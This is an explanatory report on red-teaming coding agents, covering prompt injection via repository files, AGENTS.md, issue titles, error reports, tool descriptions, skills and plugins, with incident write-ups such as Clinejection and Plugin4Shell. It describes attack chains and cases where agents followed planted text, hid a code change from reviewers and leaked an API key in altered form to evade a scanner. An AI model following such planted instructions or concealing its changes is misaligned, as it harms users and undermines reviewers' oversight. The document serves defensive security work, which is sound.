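# Continuous red-teaming of AI agents that read code, run shell commands and call tools

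## What an agent runtime is and what it means to red-team one

An agent runtime is the software that lets a language model act on a computer. By itself, a language model takes in text and produces more text. When that text contains a request to read a file, run a command, use the network or call another program, the runtime carries it out and feeds the result back to the model. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and OpenClaw are well-known examples.

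Red-teaming a runtime means attacking it, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses and fix them. The target is the whole running system, which includes the model, the *harness* (the program around the model that assembles its input, carries out its requests and enforces permissions), the tools, the project's instruction files, any add-ons and the machine underneath. In Anthropic's glossary, Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. Coding agents run command-line tools with the same permissions as their user, according to NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, so anyone who steers the agent can do much of what that user can do.

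### The working loop

Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw all run broadly the same control loop, which *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) sets out in six phases. The core of it is tiny. In the research prototype behind *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), the loop takes 18 lines of code. One pass goes like this:

1. The harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model will receive on this pass. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the context in Codex as a list: tool definitions, standing instructions, a note on what commands may touch, the current folder and, last, the user's message.
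2. The model produces either a final answer or a *tool call*, a structured request such as "run the tests" or "read this file". Nothing has happened to the machine yet. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, call this a proposal, which is the right way to think of it.
3. The harness decides whether the proposal may go ahead. It may check permissions, apply policy rules, validate the arguments or ask a person; *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) lists all of these as options, and a given harness may use few of them.
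4. If the proposal passes, the tool acts.
5. The harness adds the tool's output to the context and the loop starts again. It ends when the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a session in which a user asks an agent to fix failing tests. On the first pass the model requests a test run, which shows three failures. On the second it requests the source file and the test file. On the third it requests an edit and another test run, and the tests pass. On the fourth it only writes a short report to the user. By then the context holds test output and the contents of two files, and anyone with write access to the repository could have written any of that text.

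A refusal at step 3 does not end the session. In Claude Code, the model receives a rejection message in place of the tool's output, and Anthropic notes that the model then typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed. Users want this behavior for legitimate work, but it also means that an attacker's text stays in the context after the first attempt fails, and the model may propose another way to reach the same goal.

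The permission check also covers less than it seems to. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, finds three layers of checks in Claude Code and four in Codex, but a check on a tool call examines only the request. Once an approved command starts another program, the harness can't observe what that program does. For this reason NVIDIA also wants a sandbox, a set of limits enforced by the operating system. Even a sandbox may cover only part of the runtime. The one in Codex applies to the built-in shell tool. MCP servers are programs that offer an agent extra tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, and Bolin explains that these tools have to supply their own safeguards.

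A context has a maximum length, so as a long session fills it, the harness replaces older messages with a summary. Anthropic warns that this may lose instructions from early in the conversation. Testing an attack only in the first minute of a fresh session therefore doesn't cover the conditions a user is in after three hours.

### An invented example: the repository agent

Suppose a company has an agent that fixes bugs in its private code repository. When a developer assigns it a bug, the agent reads the report, finds the fault, edits the code, runs the tests and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague reviews before it becomes part of the main code.

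The agent has a shell on a virtual machine. From there it can reach two places on the network, the company's code host and a public package registry. One of the agent's two MCP servers connects to the issue tracker, where customers file bug reports. The other belongs to an outside firm and searches documentation for the libraries the company uses. The agent also has three skills, which are installable packages of instructions, often with scripts. The company wrote the skills for running tests and for changing the database, and the skill for writing pull-request descriptions comes from a public marketplace. A token on the machine lets the agent push branches and open pull requests, but not merge them. The repository has an instruction file, AGENTS.md, in its top-level directory.

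The agent may read and edit files in its working copy, run the tests and call both MCP servers without asking. It needs a developer's approval to run any other shell command.

| Part | What it can read | What it can change | What it can send, and where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | Source code, test output, the token, a configuration file with a database password | Files in the working copy, packages on the machine | Requests to the code host and the package registry |
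| Issue-tracker server | Bug reports and comments, including customers' | Comments and the status of reports | Comments that customers can see |
| Documentation server | Pages that the outside firm supplies | Nothing | Search queries, to the outside firm |
| Skills | Their own instructions and scripts | Whatever the shell can change | Whatever the shell can send |
| Pull-request token | Branches and pull requests | Branches and pull requests, short of merging | Code and text, to everyone with access to the repository |

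Strangers write much of what this agent reads, including the customers' bug reports, the outside firm's documentation and the published packages. Bouras and colleagues separate trusted from untrusted input more strictly. They trust the user's request, the developer's system prompt and the user's private settings. They treat everything from the repository or a command's output as untrusted, including AGENTS.md, because any contributor can change it.

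### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack that puts instructions into a model's input to make it do something its designer or user did not intend. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions meant to override those of the application's designer, as when a developer tries to get the repository agent to break the company's rules. In *indirect* prompt injection, a third party who may never use the application plants instructions in something the system will read later, as when a customer hides a line for the agent in a bug report. The victim of an indirect attack is often the user.

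Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that many people use it to mean tricking a chatbot into saying what its maker forbids, which he calls jailbreaking. He argues in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who think prompt injection means embarrassing chatbot output wrongly conclude that it is not their problem.

Prompt injection works because a model receives instructions and data in the same stream of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a field of a web form, such as the name field. Developers can prevent SQL injection by sending the values to the database separately from the command, because the database engine then never executes the values,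 whatever they contain. A language model has no such division between instructions and data. It takes a sequence of tokens (small pieces of text) and predicts the next one.

Harnesses label the text they give the model. In Codex, each item in the context has a role, and the roles rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Developers also train models to give higher-ranked text priority. This makes models more likely to follow it, but nothing enforces that priority the way a database engine enforces its division. The labels also don't always show who wrote the text. According to Anthropic, Claude Code puts the contents of a repository's CLAUDE.md file in a user message or, on some models, in a separate message with the system role. A contributor's edit to that file can therefore reach the model under the same label as the user's own request.

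Security engineers have long called this the *confused deputy* problem, in which someone with low privileges tricks a more privileged program into using its privileges for them. In a coding agent, the harness holds the user's privileges, and the model picks the files and commands they are used on. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and thinks it very possible that no one will ever fully prevent prompt injection. His argument is based on how the models work. It gives good reason to expect that some attacks will succeed, but the success rate against a particular runtime has to be measured.

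### What an attacker gains

An agent's value to an attacker depends on what it can access and do. In June 2025 Willison called the combination that makes data theft easy the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. His example was a single MCP server for GitHub, the code-hosting site, that provided all three. It could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

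The repository agent also has all three ingredients for this kind of data theft. It has access to private data (the source code, the token and the database password), reads untrusted content in bug reports, and can send data out by posting comments that customers see. A less obvious way out is a search query to the documentation server, which also sends a message to an outside firm. Completely removing any one of the three ingredients would stop this kind of theft, but the agent needs to read bug reports and source code to do its job, so in practice the company has most room to restrict what the agent sends out.

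The trifecta tests only for data theft, but an attacker may have other goals. Bouras and colleagues open with a case where a tampered test prints an official-looking notice that a signing key has changed and that the agent should put the new one into the source code. The attacker supplied the new key, so if the change goes in, the attacker can forge logins. This would work even against an agent with no way to send data out. David C uses a broader measure, defining the worst case as whatever would follow from giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. For the repository agent, that means checking the "change" column of the table as carefully as the "send" column.

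### Three kinds of fault

When an attack succeeds, the owner needs to know what to repair. Suppose a customer's bug report tells the agent to paste a configuration file containing a password into its reply, and the agent does so. The model proposed an action that nothing in the developer's request called for. The harness also failed, because it let an agent that had just read untrusted text post the password where customers could see it, without requiring anyone's approval.

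Suppose instead that the firm behind the documentation server starts selling the fragments of code it finds in the agent's search queries. The outside component is then malicious, even though the model's requests may have been sensible and the harness ran them as the company had configured it to. Skills and plugins (bundles that can add skills, tools and automatic scripts) carry the same risk, much as software packages do. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, separates the person who plants text for an agent to read from the supply-chain attacker who tampers with a part the agent depends on, and from the attacker who takes over a service it uses. The faults can combine. If a malicious server returns planted instructions, the outcome also depends on the model and the harness.

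Experimental evidence suggests that model faults and harness faults can occur separately. Bouras and colleagues ran 300 bug-repair sessions with instructions planted in a README, an instruction file, a skill, source code or test output. Under three ordinary permission schemes, the harmful action went through in 33 to 47 of 75 runs each. They also tested a harness that fixed the task's maximum permissions before the agent read any repository content, and gave each sub-agent (a helper that handles one step) only the permissions that step needed. With this harness, the harmful action went through in 3 of 75 runs, and the agent completed 68 of 75 repairs, compared with 68 to 72 under the other schemes.

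The gap was large, although the experiment was small, with five Python tasks and three tries per combination. The model itself was unchanged and could still follow the planted text, but the new harness blocked the resulting call. A tester who records only harmful outcomes would see fewer of them and miss the model's remaining weakness, which could cause harm if someone later loosens the permissions. The log therefore has to include the calls the model proposed as well as the calls the harness ran.

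### How red-teaming differs from its neighbours

In a code audit, someone reads source code and settings to look for flaws. An audit of the repository agent's harness could well find that comments on bug reports need no approval. But it could not establish how often the model will propose a harmful comment after reading a particular report, because no line of code determines that. To find out, someone has to run the agent, preferably many times, since the same input can produce different output.

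Red-teaming most closely resembles penetration testing. NIST's *penetration testing* entry describes evaluators mimicking real-world attacks to get round the security features of an application, system or network. They work within set limits of time, resources and skills, according to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. Usage of the two terms varies and overlaps. Roughly, penetration testers search a defined system for ways in, while a red team starts from an adversary's goal, such as getting the database password into a public comment, and can use any route to reach it. With an agent, a persuasive paragraph may be enough to reach that goal without any software bug.

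A fixed benchmark runs the same set of attacks against many systems, so their scores are comparable. AgentDojo, for instance, measures how vulnerable agents are when outside tools return data that contains planted instructions. A company can learn from such a score whether one model resists those attacks better than another, but it learns little about its own issue tracker or approval rules, because the benchmark does not contain them.

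Live monitoring means watching the agent in real use. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool calls, and notes that attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed calls can give early warning. Monitoring can detect attacks that nobody thought to test, but only once a real attacker tries them, with real data at risk.

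Red-teaming is *continuous* when changes to the agent and the passage of time both trigger new tests. An evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment, and NIST notes that the result may stop holding as people develop new attacks, developers train the model on further data, or the model's capabilities improve. The repository agent should be tested again after changes such as a new model version, an edit to AGENTS.md, an updated skill or a different permission rule. Some changes arrive with an ordinary software update. From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in a mode where a second model, instead of the user, reviews most actions. Anthropic notes that earlier versions started in this mode only on certain subscription plans.

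Scheduled tests are meant to catch changes the owner cannot see. An MCP server can change the list of tools it offers in the middle of a session, as Bolin mentions, even if the company has released nothing new. A new attack technique can also make last month's result out of date, even if no file in the runtime has changed.

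## How text the agent reads becomes an action it takes

An indirect prompt injection has to get through several stages before it does harm. If a customer plants an instruction in a bug report, for instance, the owner of the repository agent can try to stop it at any of the stages below, although no single defence stops every attack.

| Stage | Defence | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| An outsider writes the text | Let only known people start the agent or supply its input | A public project needs bug reports from strangers |
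| The text enters the context | Leave out whatever the task does not need, and load instruction files only from reviewed code | The agent cannot fix a bug without reading about it |
| The model treats the text as part of the task | Train the model to resist, and name the untrusted sources in its system prompt | Nothing enforces the model's priorities |
| The model proposes a tool call | Remove unneeded tools, and ask a person to approve risky calls | An approved command can start other programs |
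| The call takes effect | Use a sandbox, narrow credentials and a restricted network | Some tools may run outside the sandbox |

Microsoft (2026) recommends telling the model that issues, comments and file contents come from untrusted authors. It treats this as an extra layer that blocks simple exploits, and relies more on a design rule, the Agents Rule of Two. Under this rule, an automated workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but it also covers changes, such as a new commit.

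The third stage is hard to defend partly because the planted text seldom looks like an attack. In the cases below, it usually describes a sensible next step, such as the fix for an error message. Much of what people want from coding agents is following setup notes and recovering from errors, so a model can't simply refuse to act on such text. A filter for suspicious wording may also miss it.

### Repository files and setup instructions

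When a developer asks an agent to get an unfamiliar project running, the agent reads the setup notes and follows them. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), who work with 0DIN, Mozilla's network for investigating AI vulnerabilities, turned this behavior into an attack in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*.

The test repository contained ordinary setup notes and a Python package that would not work until the user initialised it. Claude Code installed the package, got an error and ran the command given in the error message. The command started a script that fetched a short text from a DNS record (part of the internet's address directory) and executed it. This gave the attacker a live shell on the developer's machine, with the developer's privileges. The terminal showed only two lines of routine setup messages.

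Claude Code had evaluated the setup command, but not the text that the command ran. A scanner would not find the payload in the repository, and the attacker could replace it at any time by editing the DNS record. The script executes whatever the network returns, and a careful reviewer should stop at that line, so Hall and Engelbrecht's claim that every file in the repository passes review seems too strong. The attack would also work on a developer who followed the notes by hand without reading the script, but the agent makes it more dangerous by removing the point at which a person might have read the script.

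The demonstration covers one product, with no success rate or reported reply from Anthropic. Its proposed defence is for agents to show users what a setup command will really run, including the contents of scripts and anything they fetch. An agent can display a script, but the attacker can change a fetched value after the check but before the command runs. Network limits look like the stronger defence. The repository agent can reach only its code host and the package registry, so the attacker's shell would have been unable to connect.

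A repository may also cause harm before the model reads anything. Most command-line agents run git commands at launch to identify the project and see which files have changed. Manifold Security found that an attacker could exploit this step to run code with the user's privileges, according to Expert Insights' *Hackers can get Claude Code, Cursor and other AI agents to hack*. The flaw, which Manifold calls GitSpawn, affects several products. Better resistance to prompt injection would not help if the harness runs the dangerous command without the model's involvement.

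### Instruction files

A harness loads AGENTS.md as guidance for the whole project, so an attacker who can write to that file doesn't need to disguise an instruction. In *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, NVIDIA's red team reached the file through a dependency, a library that the project downloads and builds into its own program.

The developer asked Codex to change the wording of a greeting printed by a small program. During the build, the malicious library checked whether it was running inside Codex. If so, it wrote a new AGENTS.md with instructions for the agent to add a five-minute delay to the program and not mention it. Codex complied, and also left a comment in the code asking any AI that summarised the pull request for a reviewer to leave out the delay.

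OpenAI acknowledged the report but concluded that the attack added no significant risk beyond that of a compromised dependency. OpenAI has a good case in this demonstration, since NVIDIA itself notes that the attacker must already be running code in the build environment. A library that is part of the finished program could also cause a delay without Codex.

The argument is weaker for a library used only in testing. Such a library never reaches the customer, and Codex runs it in an isolated environment, which had no internet access in NVIDIA's test. But the library could write an instruction file to get its change into the product through a pull request that appears to come from the agent.

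NVIDIA recommends pinning each dependency to an exact version, protecting AGENTS.md against modification and watching for unexpected file changes. A harness could also load AGENTS.md only from the last reviewed commit. It would then have ignored the library's version of the file, because nobody had committed it.

Models sometimes recognise a poisoned instruction file. The anonymous Jankesec Cybersecurity Blog reports that in February 2026 someone tried to plant instructions in an open-source project's CLAUDE.md, and that Claude, working as a code reviewer, identified them as an attack and refused to follow them. This is a single second-hand account, so it is weak evidence of how often a model would do the same.

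### Issue titles and pull requests

Anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue on a typical public repository, and many projects now have an agent read each one as it arrives. GitHub hides HTML comments when it displays an issue, but the model receives the raw text, so the agent may read text that the maintainer doesn't see. The researcher Aonan Guan hid instructions in such a comment, and GitHub's Copilot agent followed them after a developer assigned it the issue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*.

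GitHub at first dismissed the finding as a "known issue". Anthropic received Guan's report in October 2025, rated the problem critical, paid him $100 and revised its documentation. It published no advisory, so users did not get the usual notice to check their own setups.

People are already trying such attacks on public repositories. Microsoft found one attempt in a copy of a large documentation project, where someone had disguised an issue as a request for diagnostic telemetry. The issue led the project's bot step by step through finding a page, adding a hidden script and opening a pull request. If a maintainer had merged the change, the script could have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing payloads on the copy before attacking a real target.

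The best-documented case involves Cline, an open-source coding agent. On December 21, 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Code sorted and answered incoming issues. Any GitHub user could trigger the workflow, the agent had a shell, and the issue's title went straight into the prompt. Adnan Khan, a security researcher who writes as adnanthekhan, in *Clinejection*, showed how an attacker could get from there to Cline's users:

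1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like a tool error and tells the agent to install a package.
2. The agent installs it, and the package runs the attacker's code at once, before the model can inspect it.
3. That code cannot change Cline's source, because the workflow has few permissions. But it can replace files in a cache (a store of reusable build files) that other workflows in the repository share.
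4. Overnight, the workflow that publishes Cline's test releases loads the altered files and runs them, which exposes its publishing credentials.
5. Those credentials also work for the normal releases, so the attacker can send an update to every user.

Khan tested the first two steps on his own copy of the repository, using Claude Opus 4.5. The agent ran his code in every attempt, though he doesn't say how many he made. He reported the flaw on January 1, 2026, got no substantive answer to that report or his follow-ups, and published it on February 9.

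According to Cline's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company removed the workflow within 30 minutes. It then tried to cancel the exposed credentials, but deleted the wrong token for npm, the registry that distributes Cline's command-line program. npm's management page showed no active tokens, so the staff believed they had finished.

On February 17, someone used the token that still worked to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw. This version remained available for about eight hours. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and the editor extensions, which had caused most of the concern, were unaffected. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Endor Labs, a software security firm, considered the overall impact low.

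How the attacker got the token is less certain than many retellings suggest. Khan found signs of cache tampering between January 31 and February 3. He calls the issue workflow the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it. The investigation *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* concludes more definitely that the attacker found Khan's test attack before he published it, then used prompt injection on the issue workflow.

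Most of the failed controls had little to do with the model. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in this setting is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". The shared cache and the long-lived tokens then let an attacker who had compromised a minor workflow publish software. Cline has since removed the issue agent, stopped using the cache for releases and replaced its npm tokens with short-lived credentials tied to a specific build. When it cancels a credential, it now also checks the credential itself to confirm the cancellation, which would have caught the mistake in February.

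### Why build pipelines are a hard case

Cline's issue agent ran in a build pipeline, the automated system that tests, packages and publishes a project's software. Pipelines run on temporary machines called runners, which may hold the cloud credentials and publishing tokens they need for this work. On a public project, strangers can supply the text that an agent on a runner reads.

Nobody monitors the runner to answer approval prompts or notice odd commands, so the owner has to decide in advance which tool calls to allow. If the repository is public, an attacker can usually read those choices in its workflow files.

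Microsoft found a flaw in Claude Code's GitHub Action, which runs Claude Code in a pipeline. To protect credentials, Anthropic's harness removed them from the environment in which shell commands ran. But the file-reading tool ran inside the harness's own process without this protection, so it could read a system file containing the Anthropic API key.

In the text it planted, Microsoft described the job as a compliance review and asked for the key in a slightly altered form. The model supplied the key in that form, and GitHub's scanner for leaked secrets did not recognise it. Depending on the workflow, the attacker could then collect the key from a web request, an issue comment or the public log. Microsoft reported the flaw on April 29, 2026, and Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files in version 2.1.128 on May 5.

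The testers had first run a frontier model against the action for an hour without giving it the source code, and found nothing useful. They succeeded after they gave the model the code and directed its work, so a clean result from a short test without the code would have been misleading.

Checks on who may start an agent can fail too. GMO Flatt Security found that one mode of the same action did not verify that a human had triggered it, although another mode did. An outsider could therefore supply text to workflows meant to be closed to outsiders. The firm used the issue workflow in Anthropic's Claude Code repository as its example.

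At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on all three major vendors. He had stolen pipeline secrets from the vendors' own repositories, running in their default configurations, as Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, describes the results and the replies:

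- In Anthropic's repository, a GitHub issue led Claude Code to run the attacker's code, which could read files and steal credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned the flaw a public identifier, CVE-2026-54316.
- In Google's, the attack got past restrictions on which shell commands Gemini CLI could run, and could have led to tampering with software that Google distributes. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when no user is present.
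- In OpenAI's, an attacker could write instructions into AGENTS.md during one stage of a Codex workflow, and later stages would load them. OpenAI separated the stages in its own repository and documented the file as an untrusted input.

OpenAI's reply to Novee went further than its reply to NVIDIA, which makes sense because NVIDIA's attacker needed a compromised library, while Novee's attacks began with a single issue. Underhill notes that other organizations may still be exposed if they let several stages share a writable folder, since OpenAI's change to its own repository does not affect theirs.

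Novee blames the harnesses more than the models. The Microsoft case supports this, because if the file-reading tool had run under the same restrictions as the shell, the model could not have obtained the key even by following the planted text.

### Error reports and terminal output

An outsider may have written part of an error message, which is easy to forget because programs produce these messages automatically. Tenet Security, which specializes in protecting AI agents, exploited this through Sentry, a service that collects errors from running applications. A website that uses Sentry contains a public key that visitors' browsers use to send error reports, so anyone can copy the key and send a false report.

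Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes an attack it calls "agentjacking". The fake report includes a section formatted like Sentry's own advice on how to resolve an error. When a developer asks an agent to deal with the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the section for genuine advice and runs the attacker's package on the developer's machine.

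*New "Agentjacking" Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the attack worked 85% of the time across Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, even when the prompt told the agent to ignore untrusted data. This figure is hard to use without knowing how many attempts each agent faced or which actions it could take without approval. Accounts of the targets also differ. Tenet Security mentions more than 100 agents "in controlled testing", while SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* mentions assistants at more than 100 companies, including a Fortune 100 technology firm.

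Tenet's largest number, 2,388 exposed organizations, refers to those whose keys would accept a false report, whether or not they have an agent that reads Sentry errors. The number at risk could be much smaller.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on June 3, 2026, and Sentry added a content filter. SC Media notes that a broader fix remains difficult. Sentry cannot easily make the key secret, since every visitor's browser needs it, and an attacker can reword a report to get past a filter. The agent's owner has better options, such as requiring approval before the agent installs any package the project does not already use.

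Terminal output carries the same risk on a smaller scale. The 0DIN attack depended on an error message printed by the attacker's package, and the title in Khan's test imitated an error message.

### Web pages

Internet access gives an attacker a place to plant text and a way to get data out. Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent* examines the internet access that OpenAI added to the cloud version of Codex in June 2025. OpenAI left it off by default, but users could allow full access, only chosen domains, or only the sites that supply common software packages. With full access, an attacker could use a planted instruction to take over the agent and send the user's code and secrets to any server. The instruction could come from a GitHub issue, so a short list of allowed domains helps even users who never send the agent to a dubious website.

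A web page can also send prompts to an agent that never opened it. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* describes a flaw in Kanban, a component of Cline's command-line program that runs a small server on the developer's machine. The server did not check which website a connection came from, so any site the developer visited in a browser could connect to it, read the agent's messages and send prompts to a running session. This was enough to execute code. The vulnerability is an old kind, and the conventional fix is to check the origin of each connection. Limiting the agent's own browsing would not have helped, because the prompts arrived through the developer's browser.

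### Tool descriptions and results

A model needs a tool's description before it can call the tool, and harnesses commonly put these descriptions in the system prompt. Whoever writes an MCP server can therefore write part of the text that the model has learned to give the highest priority. The server's author also controls the results of each call.

In *Exploit Tool Invocation Prompt for Tool Behavior Hijacking in LLM-Based Agentic System*, Xie, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested what an attacker could do with tool descriptions and tool results. A revised version of the study covers six coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Cline, each tested with several models. The researchers first tried to extract the agent's hidden prompt, which contains its tool-call format and the safety rules it gives the model. They then used what they had learned to write malicious tool descriptions and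 results designed to make the agent run their code.

The first phase succeeded on 19 of 25 combinations of agent and model, and the second succeeded on every combination tested. These counts do not measure how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

When Xie and colleagues put the whole attack into a tool's description, it worked mainly on agents built into code editors. Claude Code resisted that version but ran the attacker's code when they split the attack between the description and the tool's results. A test that tries each channel separately could miss a split attack.

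Cline's prompt makes a safety check depend on the same model an attacker would try to influence. For every shell command, the model fills in a field stating whether the command needs the user's approval. If the user has turned on automatic approval, the harness relies on that answer. An attacker who can influence the model can then get it to mark a dangerous command as safe, and the command runs without the user being asked. Some system prompts try to prevent this by stating that tool descriptions must not alter the agent's security practices, but that rule is only more text in the model's input. A check in the harness that classified commands without using the model would be harder to manipulate.

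Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker's tool is already part of the agent's setup, which makes their attack harder to start than one that needs only a GitHub issue. The obvious defence is for owners to review each server before they install it, but the server's author can change the tool's description after the review.

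## Skills, plugins and tool servers that change after review

Skills, plugins, an MCP server's tool descriptions and the extensions that connect an agent to a code editor can all change after the agent's owner has reviewed them. A week after a reviewer approves one version, the runtime may have loaded another, possibly from a different author.

### What an add-on brings into the runtime

A skill adds text to the agent's context. *AI Skills as an Emerging Attack Surface in Critical Sectors* (Kropotov, Yarochkin and Gelfand) defines skills as human-readable instructions combined with logic that a language model interprets. An ordinary sentence in a skill can therefore work like a line of code. Any scripts in the skill run with the agent's permissions.

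A plugin can also add scripts that the harness runs automatically at a set moment, such as the start of a session, without the model proposing them. As with the GitSpawn flaw, a model's ability to resist planted instructions gives no protection against these scripts.

An MCP server adds tools and often needs its own credential, such as a token for the issue tracker. If another company hosts the server, that company can change the server's behavior without changing any file the agent's owner can inspect.

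Plugins inherit the agent's permissions by default, according to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, so a malicious one seldom has to bypass any security controls. AIR, a security company, sells a managed marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and it is the only source for several of the figures below.

Even a skill that isn't malicious can help an attacker who reads it. Companies write their working methods and decision rules into skills, and Kropotov and colleagues warn that this makes the files valuable to intruders. For instance, the repository agent's skill for changing the database would show an intruder how the company makes those changes.

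### Why a malware scan can miss a harmful skill

Malware scanners typically look for known malicious code and suspicious operations in programs, but a harmful skill may contain neither. Suppose an update to the repository agent's marketplace skill for writing pull-request descriptions adds a one-sentence instruction to include the project's configuration "so that reviewers can reproduce the setup". This would be harmless in many projects, and an honest author might well have written it. But this company's configuration file contains the database password, so the agent would copy the password into a pull request that everyone with access to the repository can read.

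A scanner that used a language model could flag the sentence as odd. But to identify it as dangerous, the scanner would also need information about what the configuration file contains and who reads the pull requests. It lacks that information because it examines the skill on its own, before anyone has connected it to a particular runtime.

To test how far a fake skill could get, AIR built one called brand-landingpage, which offered to design a web page with a Google tool and was aimed at people without technical training. According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR submitted the skill to a marketplace repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 GitHub stars, then promoted it with an Instagram ad. Every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

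The stars were as misleading as the scans, because users had given them to the whole collection, not to the skill AIR had just added.

AIR says the skill reached roughly 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. It later wrote that it "seized control" of them, a strong phrase for a payload that collected only the user's email address. AIR argues that a real attacker could have used the same position to read files or reach internal systems. That seems right for agents with broad permissions, but the test did not measure how many of the 26,000 had such permissions. The Hacker News (2026) advises readers to be skeptical of the number, since AIR is the only source for it and ended its write-up with a pitch for its own skill marketplace.

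The experiment is better evidence about the scanners, although AIR chose which ones to try. Based on it, The Hacker News recommends checking what a skill points to as well as the files inside it. If a skill's instructions include reading a web page, that page can change after the skill passes a scan, as the DNS record could in the 0DIN attack.

### From publication to a change of owner

Several parties handle an add-on before and after its review. At each stage, the agent's owner relies on something an attacker may be able to change.

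| Stage | What the owner relies on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | The name shows who wrote the add-on | A stranger registers the name |
| Review | The reviewed files contain everything the agent will follow | The files link to a page that someone edits later |
| Pinning | The pin selects one exact version | The harness does not check which version it received |
| Installation | The marketplace delivers what the author released | An attacker replaces the marketplace's copy |
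| Automatic update | The next version is as safe as the last | The author waits for users, then adds harmful code |
| Change of owner | The same person still controls the project | An attacker takes over the repository |

The first row describes a gap that the security firm Koi found in several AI code editors. Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae are built on Microsoft's VS Code and had inherited its list of recommended extensions. But they download extensions from a different registry, Open VSX, where some of the recommended names didn't exist. Anyone could have registered those names and uploaded malicious code, which the editors would have recommended to their users.

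Koi claimed several of the names to keep attackers out. The Hacker News' *VS Code Forks Recommend Missing Extensions* (2026) reports that Koi's empty placeholder for a PostgreSQL database extension was installed at least 500 times. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have fixed the problem, and the Eclipse Foundation, which runs Open VSX, has tightened its rules.

A Cursor user describes a related failure in the forum post *Flawed extension scanning*. After the user installed an extension in VS Code, someone else claimed its name on Open VSX. When Cursor imported the user's extensions, it installed the new owner's version, which the user found was sending data to an outside website. This is one person's account, but it shows how an installer can install the wrong package if it matches packages by name without checking that they have the same author.

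Zenity Labs, a security research group, found copies of real skills under slightly misspelled names on skills.sh, a public registry run by the software company Vercel. The copies were harmless when published, so even a careful review that day would have found nothing wrong. Once enough people had installed them, the attackers changed them to steal credentials.

One family of these skills had more than 1.7 million installs. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* notes that this figure counts downloads, and a single user or automated system can download a skill many times. The number of victims could be far smaller.

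An attacker who takes over an existing skill does not have to find users for it. AIR calls this SkillJacking, and reports that 925 skills already in use had been hijacked from their maintainers through the repositories behind them, affecting 134,000 agents. The second figure is an estimate of the skills' reach, and neither figure measures how many machines had data stolen. An "agent" could mean a download, an installation or a person, and those counts can differ widely. No independent count supports AIR's figures, and large figures help AIR sell its products.

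The method is plausible whatever the true total is, because a skill's users trust an address, and their agents will keep fetching from it if someone else gains control of it.

### Plugin4Shell

Pinning should protect users from a change of owner. A marketplace reviews one snapshot of a plugin's code and records its commit hash, a string that the version-control system git calculates from the snapshot. Any change to the code produces a different hash, so an agent that installs only the pinned commit should run exactly what the reviewer read, even if an attacker now controls the repository.

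In May 2026, AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI each requested the pinned commit from git but did not check that they had received it.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) explains how an attacker could exploit the missing check. A git branch, which is a named line of development, can have a name that looks exactly like a commit hash. If a name matches both a branch and a commit, git chooses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make the agent install unreviewed code while reporting a clean installation at the approved commit. Gemini CLI had a different fault with the same outcome. It fetched the right commit, but a later step could select an attacker's branch instead.

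The hash worked properly, but the agents used it only to request the code and never checked that the code they received matched it. The fix is for the harness to check which commit is on the disk after fetching the plugin, and stop if it differs from the pin. Constantin says this takes one line.

AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to do anything. Claude Code and Codex update plugins in the background by default, and each update repeated the faulty step. When the marketplace moved its pin to a newer version, the attacker's code could reach everyone who already had the plugin. Even if the marketplace reviewed the new version first, the attacker could submit harmless code for review and deliver different code to the agents.

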